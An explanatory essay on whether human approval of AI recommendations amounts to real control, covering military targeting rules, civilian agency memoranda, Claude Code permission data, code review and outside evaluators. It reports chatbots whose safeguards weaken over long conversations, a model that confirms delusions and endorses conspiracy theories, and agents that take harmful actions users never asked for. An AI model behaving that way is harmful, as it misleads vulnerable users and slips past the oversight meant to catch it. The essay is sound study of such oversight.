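The Pentagon responds to fears about AI in war by saying that a person makes the final decision, whichever company supplies the model. Civilian agencies say much the same about benefits and medical claims. Human approval is a rule that a person must accept an AI recommendation or action before it takes effect. Agencies can adopt it easily because they don't have to change the model. The approving official has the authority to refuse, but effective control also requires that the official be able to tell a bad recommendation from a good one in the time available.

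### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank and leaving the weapon to find examples does not count as selecting a target.

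Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that trained operators can understand its controls. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

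Nobody has defined "appropriate levels". The Arms Control Association said the 2023 revision again left the term unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been very significant (CNAS 2023).

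Flexible wording makes sense because no single minimum would suit both a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile attack and officers who may have days to plan a strike on a building. But the wording also makes it hard to say when an officer has exercised too little judgement. If an officer approves 100 targets at ten seconds each, the directive provides no number or test for judging that inappropriate.

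The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Suppose a program recommends a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a pilot drops an ordinary guided bomb on it. The bomb needs no senior review because a person selected the target, and the program that recommended it probably falls outside the directive.

### The rule for civilian agencies

The main US rule for civilian government work is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services.

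An agency can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It can argue that the AI's output is only one of several considerations and therefore not a principal basis for the decision. But if staff read only the recommendation and not the rest of the file, the recommendation is the principal basis for their decision, however the agency describes the process.

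Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and train and assess the people who operate it. They must also collect feedback, provide "suitable" human oversight, and let affected people seek a human review and appeal where appropriate. "Suitable" is a vague term, like the Pentagon's "appropriate". The official who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment, but the signature covers a whole use of AI, and the official may never see an individual case.

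| | Directive 3000.09 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI used by or for federal agencies, with extra duties for high-impact uses |
| Standard for the human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use |
| Check before use | Two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons | Testing and an impact assessment with an independent reviewer from within the agency |
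| Who may waive it | Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need | The agency's chief AI officer, with a written justification |
| Outside its scope | Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons | AI that is a component of a national security system |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them.

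There is little public evidence of how well agencies met the April deadline. Published waivers show which safeguards an agency has set aside, but not how the remaining ones work. The required practices do not include counting how often staff reject the AI's recommendations, so an agency could comply fully without knowing whether its reviewers ever catch a mistake.

### AI that falls between the two rules

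Targeting software can fall outside both documents, because it is not a weapon and is often part of a national security system. It is then covered mostly by guidance. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the 2021 document as a memo and "not a department instruction".

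The GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and some projects were still at an early stage. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

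The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so ten officials are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the staffing figures. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials did not expect to fill the others. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that a council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April, 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete.

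The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and gave other officials the same time to write a policy for AI in national security systems. It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander can meet that definition without approving anything in advance, so the memorandum does not by itself guarantee that a person will decide first.

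### Approval in the Iran war

Fox News (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. Claude was one of the models used. The use of AI in that war is well documented, but the claim that humans made the final decisions is supported almost entirely by officials' own statements.

In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both statements could be true even if human review were very weak. When an officer accepts a target proposed by a program, the officer has formally selected it, even if the review took only five seconds. To judge how much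 officers contributed, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations they received, what else they looked at and how many they rejected. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of this.

One strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV does not link the strike to an AI recommendation, so the strike is not evidence that an officer wrongly trusted a machine. It does illustrate a risk that approval alone cannot remove. If the records behind a target are wrong or out of date, an officer who checks the same records will probably approve it in good faith. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help catch such errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person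 to examine.

The military is also preparing for a smaller human role. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text says that humans currently initiate actions, and it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for the results. The chapter does not contradict the official's statement about the present, because it is about the future.

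Moving from approval to monitoring would change what happens when the human does nothing. When a strike needs approval, a distracted officer delays it. Under monitoring, the strike goes ahead unless the officer notices a problem and intervenes in time. Requiring approval adds little if the officer merely clicks through recommendations, but a careful officer would lose much of their control over strikes under monitoring.

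More people will soon be judging AI recommendations. The Vanguard USA cites a report that the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts on Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform. Wider access could spread the work and give each person more time per recommendation, or it could leave recommendations to people with less training in judging them.

### Approval in medical claims and job centres

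Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, provides a civilian comparison. In June 2025 the agency that runs it announced WISeR, a scheme to begin in six states in January 2026. Under it, technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. The agency promised that licensed clinicians would make every final decision to refuse payment.

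Requiring a clinician for refusals is sensible, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. But the companies are paid partly according to how much spending refusals avoid, so a company gains when its reviewers agree with a recommended refusal. A conscientious clinician may ignore that incentive, but patients can't tell from the promise of clinician review alone. Figures on how often clinicians overrule the AI would make the promise much more reassuring.

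From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring program, much simpler than frontier AI systems, to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Poland has since abolished the system.

The Polish figure means that the program in effect determined the outcome of nearly every case. It doesn't prove that the staff were careless, because if the program was right 99% of the time, they should have accepted 99% of its results. But an official who claimed that staff made the decisions would have needed some evidence that so few changes were enough.

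### What experiments have found

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Either can make an approval rule fail.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine's advice, and for aversion to AI advice in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course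 might therefore worsen reviewers' judgment until they had further training.

The participants were members of the public, and the advice did not come from a modern language model. Trained officers might do better, but they would also face fatigue and pressure from superiors that a survey cannot reproduce.

A small 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues used a system closer to current ones. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The errors lowered their scores even though the doctors were qualified to spot them and free to ignore the advice. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, and errors in half the cases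 are far more than most agencies would tolerate. But rarer errors might be harder to notice, since reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

In 2022, before most governments had begun to use language models, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that such policies can make matters worse, because a promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame to the person who approves its recommendations. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. M-25-21 partly meets this standard. It requires agencies to assess the operators of high-impact AI, but not to show that those operators catch errors.

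Experiments also support human approval. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis and found that people working with AI generally did better than people working alone. On average, though, the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

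Those experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, they will presumably outperform people at more tasks, which weakens the case for having people second-guess every recommendation. But a person may still have information the model lacks. A caseworker who has met a family, or an officer who knows that a barracks became a school last year, can correct a system that is otherwise more accurate than they are.

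### 9.6 minutes for each decision

A rule that officials must approve AI recommendations can leave open how much time they have to review each one. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and an AI system sends them 1,000 recommendations a day. If nobody takes a break, they have 9,600 minutes in total, or 9.6 minutes for each recommendation.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the reviewers catch 40% of them, 30 wrong decisions take effect, compared with ten if they catch 80%. Three times as many people suffer from a wrong decision in the first case, even though the rule, the staff and the number of signatures are the same in both.

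The number of rejections does not show which case an agency is in. Reviewers who reject 40 of 1,000 recommendations a day, or 4%, may have caught 40 of the 50 errors. If they had picked the 40 at random, they would have caught about two errors, rejected about 38 sound recommendations, and let about 48 errors through.

Agencies often buy AI to handle more cases. If a system produced 5,000 recommendations a day and the number of staff stayed the same, officials would have less than two minutes to review each one, but managers might still describe the process as human approval.

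The agency could use its reviewers' time better if it knew where errors were likely. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are of a difficult type that contains 40 of the 50 errors, and a thorough check takes 45 minutes. Checking all 200 would take 9,000 minutes and leave 45 seconds for each of the other 800. If thorough checks caught 90% of the errors in the difficult group and quick checks caught none, 14 wrong decisions would take effect, less than half the 30 that get through when reviewers spread their time evenly and catch 40%. The plan fails if the errors are elsewhere, so the agency would still have to check some of the easy cases thoroughly.

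If a more accurate model got only one recommendation in 1,000 wrong, each reviewer would see an error about once in 20 working days and would probably get worse at spotting them. But even if the reviewers missed every error, only one wrong decision a day would take effect, compared with the ten that good reviewers let through in the original example. Improving the model can therefore protect people more than improving the review, even though the reviewers' approval becomes a weaker check.

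Some errors matter much more than others, which is a strong reason to keep a person involved in the most serious decisions. A mistaken strike on a school cannot be undone, so it is a far more serious error than wrongly stopping a family's benefit for a month, which the agency can repay.

### What approval is good for

Approval still has value when reviewers miss many errors, because it makes an identifiable person responsible for the outcome. A victim, a court or a superior officer then has someone to question, and a commander who expects questions may look harder at a doubtful target. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have known better. An official who has 30 seconds to act on an unexplained score takes the blame but lacks the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires.

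The power to refuse is useful even when an official rarely uses it. An officer who cannot interpret a model's reasoning may still recognise a plainly unlawful order, and has a chance to stop it if the system needs the officer's consent. Removing the officer would remove this protection, even if the officer's ordinary decisions added nothing. A system that needs many people's consent is also harder for one leader to abuse than one that carries out orders by itself.

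But officials must be able to refuse a recommendation in practice, as the Alan Turing Institute's standard for meaningful control implies. They need information that did not come from the model, such as the original documents or readings from a second sensor, and a workable way to handle the case after saying no. The Pentagon staff who replaced Claude with Excel had an alternative, though a slow one. An office that has lost the staff who did the work by hand cannot reject many recommendations without its work stopping.

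Managers also influence how often reviewers refuse AI recommendations. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a written justification and a meeting, tired reviewers will approve doubtful cases. A manager who wanted independent judgement could ask for a short reason for either decision and make sure that honest but mistaken refusals didn't lower anyone's performance rating.

Expertise and time don't guarantee a good decision either. The OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert had far more technical knowledge than most officials will have, but they misjudged how serious it was.

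### Counting refusals and reversals

Agencies could find out fairly cheaply whether their reviewers exercise control. They could start with the records their computers probably already keep of how long each official had a file open, which documents the official read, and whether the official approved, changed or refused the recommendation. These records would be enough to show that an official who regularly approves 40-page files within 20 seconds isn't exercising control.

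An agency would have to test whether slower reviewers catch errors. It could mix recommendations it knows are wrong into their ordinary work and stop any they approve from taking effect. If reviewers caught 40 out of 100 such errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's own mistakes, because reviewers who catch obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

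Experts could also re-examine a random sample of approved cases. In the example above, assuming no wrongful refusals, an audit of 500 approvals would find about 15 wrong decisions if reviewers caught 40% of errors, and about five if they caught 80%. A random audit is more informative than a count of successful appeals, because many people never appeal and those who do aren't typical. Experts should re-examine some refusals too, because an agency might otherwise mistake reflexive rejection for careful review.

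An agency could test whether AI recommendations sway its reviewers by having half of them record their own decision before they see the AI's. If both groups caught the same share of errors, automation bias would not be much of a problem at that agency. If the reviewers who decided first caught far more, the agency could improve its decisions by having every reviewer decide first, which would only add some time to each case.

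The Pentagon could run the same tests in exercises, using simulated targets that include schools and hospitals listed under outdated military names. For real operations, it could tell the congressional armed services committees how many targets the AI recommended, the median time officers spent on each, the share they rejected, and how many approved strikes investigators later found to be mistaken. These totals would not identify any target. If officers had rejected a meaningful share for good reasons and few approved strikes proved wrong, that would be good evidence that humans make the final decisions. If they had accepted nearly everything within seconds, the Pentagon would have to defend the process by the accuracy of the software.

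## How much control heavy users keep and give up

An agency can require its officials to approve AI recommendations, but most other heavy users decide for themselves how closely to watch the AI. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, average 20 hours a week with the tool. With that much practice, people might learn which jobs they can safely hand over and when to step in, or they might just stop looking. It is hard to tell from outside which has happened, because in both cases the person checks less.

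### From approving each step to watching

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could switch on automatic approval to let the agent act without asking, and they could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

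Both figures can rise together because experienced users interrupt the agent instead of refusing individual steps. Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to repair a program and goes wrong at step 25. A new user approves 24 steps and refuses the next, which does not count as an interruption. An experienced user watches the agent work without approving each step and interrupts it at step 26 or 27. Both stop the agent, but the experienced user avoids 24 approvals and lets one or two bad steps through. That is worthwhile if the steps can be undone. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, were irreversible.

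Anthropic concludes that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. It concedes that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users may approve actions manually only because the default settings require it. Other explanations are possible. A turn may last longer when nobody has to approve each action, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

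Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to go on alone in 7%. A user who interrupts to name the right database is directing the work, but might still miss a command that deletes that database.

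The best evidence for skilled delegation comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and better models could explain both changes even if the staff got no better at supervising.

### What manual approval was worth

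People who switched off manual approval may not have given up much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is to be expected because most commands are harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. They seem to think hard about what the agent is going to do and very little about each step.

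Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that reviews each action before it happens blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

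The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably made them less attentive, much as automation bias affects officials, although people who click without reading may also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and programmers with their own data at stake might read more carefully. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half of what the automated check caught. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it has a commercial reason to promote, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those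 with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so this difference is a correlation and may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each setting.

In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. On this evidence, a user who accepts the default loses little protection. But the user also gives up some control to Anthropic, which now uses a classifier to determine which actions are too risky, under rules the user can only partly adjust. I worry more about the 25% of interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, because neither a person nor the classifier approves the agent's steps before it takes them.

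### Twice the output, thinner review

Programmers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when a colleague reviews the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone normally reads before the team merges it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

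| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The company met its target, but pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving twice as many as before without comment.

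He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and estimated that AI use raised output by about half. The size of that effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. The fall in human review is a company-wide trend. An overload of work could explain it, but the company also chose to send more changes through automated review.

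Reverting a change means undoing it after it has been merged. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, falling slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because a team can revert only the faults it notices. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault and developers find and revert 40% of those, or 2% of all changes. If 8% of changes were faulty and developers found and reverted only a quarter of them, they would still revert 2% of all changes, but the share with a fault left in place would double from 3% to 6%.

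These percentages are invented, but He and colleagues make the same general point. Revert rates miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that works today but will be hard to maintain, and a growing volume of changes dilutes the rates. The rate would also stay flat if the automated reviewers were working well. The company could find out more by tracing each serious failure to the change that caused it and by comparing changes that a person had read with similar changes that nobody had read.

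People who run many agents at once get even less review from colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from people running fleets of agents. Agents can't explain the whole difference, because this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the group's rate has since fallen to about 40%. Agents might therefore account for a fall closer to 10 percentage points than 50, though this group's agents produce the most unread code.

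### Safeguards in long conversations

People who talk to a chatbot for hours rely on the developer's safeguards differently because nobody else may be reading the conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Safeguards can fail this way without the deliberate effort red teams make to bypass them, and people who talk the longest are most exposed.

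OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in later chats. The company also reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm someone else.

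These claims are hard to reconcile because a model that is already 95% reliable cannot improve by 50%. The tests in May were presumably harder or measured something else. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so an improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. All of the reported figures come from the company's own tests.

An outside test published in November 2026 was much less encouraging. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations, which researchers judged with help from three experienced mental health support workers. The researchers gave the models the same signs of distress either all at once or gradually. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the workers' standards in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs came all at once, but in only 3 to 6% when they came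 gradually. Claude Sonnet 5 met the standards in 68 to 97% of conversations, and Claude Opus 5 in 59 to 87%.

Other professionals might have set easier standards, but strict standards alone would not explain why the same signs produced such different results. OpenAI could fairly object if the test left out ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are part of the product, not the model. The results for Claude suggest that a developer can prevent much of the decline in long conversations.

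Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The states have not yet proved their claims. OpenAI pointed to protections such as parental controls and reminders to take a break.

### Judgement and dependence

People who can close the chat at any moment may still defer to the model on what to believe or want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Handing work to a machine doesn't by itself meet this definition, so a sailor who forgets how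 to steer by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but not control of their life.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because the model confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgements, or their personal decisions, were rarer. These figures exclude mild cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

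The researchers also looked for signs that users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have taken on a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

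The study counted conversations rather than people, which limits what we can learn from it about heavy users. Someone who has ten conversations a day would reach 1,300 conversations in a little over four months, but severe cases are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a few people may have had many of them. Conversations in which users seemed more dependent on Claude had more disempowerment potential, but a crisis in someone's life could cause both.

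Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Training models to please users could therefore make this problem worse, and user satisfaction is poor evidence that users remain in control. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude classified the conversations, though its ratings were mostly close to those of human checkers. The finding about approval ratings is more credible because it doesn't obviously serve Anthropic's interests.

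*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more compulsive in their use of it.

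This result does not prove that heavy use harms people, because the researchers randomised only the topics and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, and although the researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, they could not adjust for later events, such as a relationship ending in the second week. They also had no group without a chatbot. Hardly anyone in the trial was a heavy user. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the highest was less than 28 minutes, about a sixth of the time the average Claude Code user spends with that tool each day.

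A companion study of heavier users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey replies. It compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The two groups' survey answers differed only slightly, and people chose whether to reply. OpenAI staff helped write both papers about their own product.

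The two papers make it fairly likely that heavy use and dependence go together for a minority of users, but not that heavy use causes the dependence. Researchers could test that by randomly choosing half of a group of heavy users and asking them to cut their use sharply for a month. If those people became less lonely and less dependent than the rest, heavy use was causing some of the harm. If nothing changed, heavy use would look more like a symptom of these problems.

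### Planting errors in users' own work

The evidence on agents fits skilled delegation in some parts of the work and lost oversight in others. Experienced users choose what to hand over, reject plans they dislike and step in to correct the agent. They appear to be bad at checking a long series of small steps, and their colleagues read less of the result. Nobody has measured whether an experienced user who watches an agent stops its serious mistakes in time. Anthropic knows how often users interrupt but not how often they should have. In its experiment, it knew exactly when the testers should have refused, but the testers were not overseeing their own projects.

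A better measurement would combine the two. A developer could, with consent, plant errors in an agent's work on users' own projects and count the share that users stopped, whether by refusing a step, interrupting the agent or catching the mistake in review. An agency could likewise plant errors in its reviewers' cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting such errors to test human approval of financial agents.

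The developer should follow the same people from their first sessions to their 750th. If they stopped 30 of 100 planted errors as beginners and 60 after they had moved from approving each step to watching, they would have become better supervisors. If they stopped only 10 while interrupting twice as often, their interruptions would mostly be about speed and preference, and they would have lost oversight without noticing. The developer should also require a randomly chosen group of experienced users to approve every step, because it could not otherwise separate the effect of watching from the effect of experience.

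How much control heavy users keep may well depend on how many agents they run. Someone who divides an hour equally among ten agents can watch each for six minutes. If each agent acts every ten seconds, the ten take 3,600 actions in that hour, and the user sees about 360 of them. A skilled user will pick the riskiest moments to watch, but control over the other 3,240 depends on automated checks and on whether someone can undo any damage later.

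## Who checks claims of control, and what they can enforce

OpenAI tested its own monitors, Anthropic tested its own permission checks, and the Pentagon vouches for its own officers' review of targets. All three benefit if people believe their claims. To protect the public from a false assurance, an outsider must discover that it is false and then get someone to act.

How well a checker can verify claims of control depends on what it may inspect, who pays it, whether it may publish its findings, and whether it can compel changes or stop a model's use.

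| Checker | Access | Who pays | May it publish? | Can it compel a change? | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to provide | UK government | Yes, often without naming the developer | No | No |
| CAISI, its US counterpart | What developers agree to provide | US government | Yes | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No fee from Anthropic for its autumn study | Yes, with redactions it may dispute in public | No | No |
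| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Yes, but not about unreleased models | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | No | No |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to a model | EU budget | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes, with fines | Can seek withdrawal from the EU market and fine a refusal |
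| State attorneys general | Subpoenas | State | Yes, in court filings | Through a court | Through a court |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents and testimony | US government | Yes, in complaints and orders | Through an order, settlement or court | Sometimes, by the same means |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and subpoenas | US government | Usually | No, they recommend | No |
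| Government Accountability Office | Agency records | Congress | Yes, apart from classified material | No, it recommends | No |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Test data on major programmes | Pentagon | Reports to Congress | No | Major weapons need its report before full production |

The evaluators who can see the most of a developer's internal workings have no power over it, and the authorities that do have power are outside the developer and mostly have to ask for evidence.

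### Evaluators who work by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but it tests models under agreements with the companies. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), says developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous. AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers have good reason to want such flaws found before an attacker finds them, but less reason to invite checks on whether they break their own rules.

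The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with such bodies as voluntary.

Private evaluators have sometimes seen more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

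Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't show whether the company's monitors cover every use, or what staff do when they receive an alert. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company.

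### What the embedded evaluators received

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

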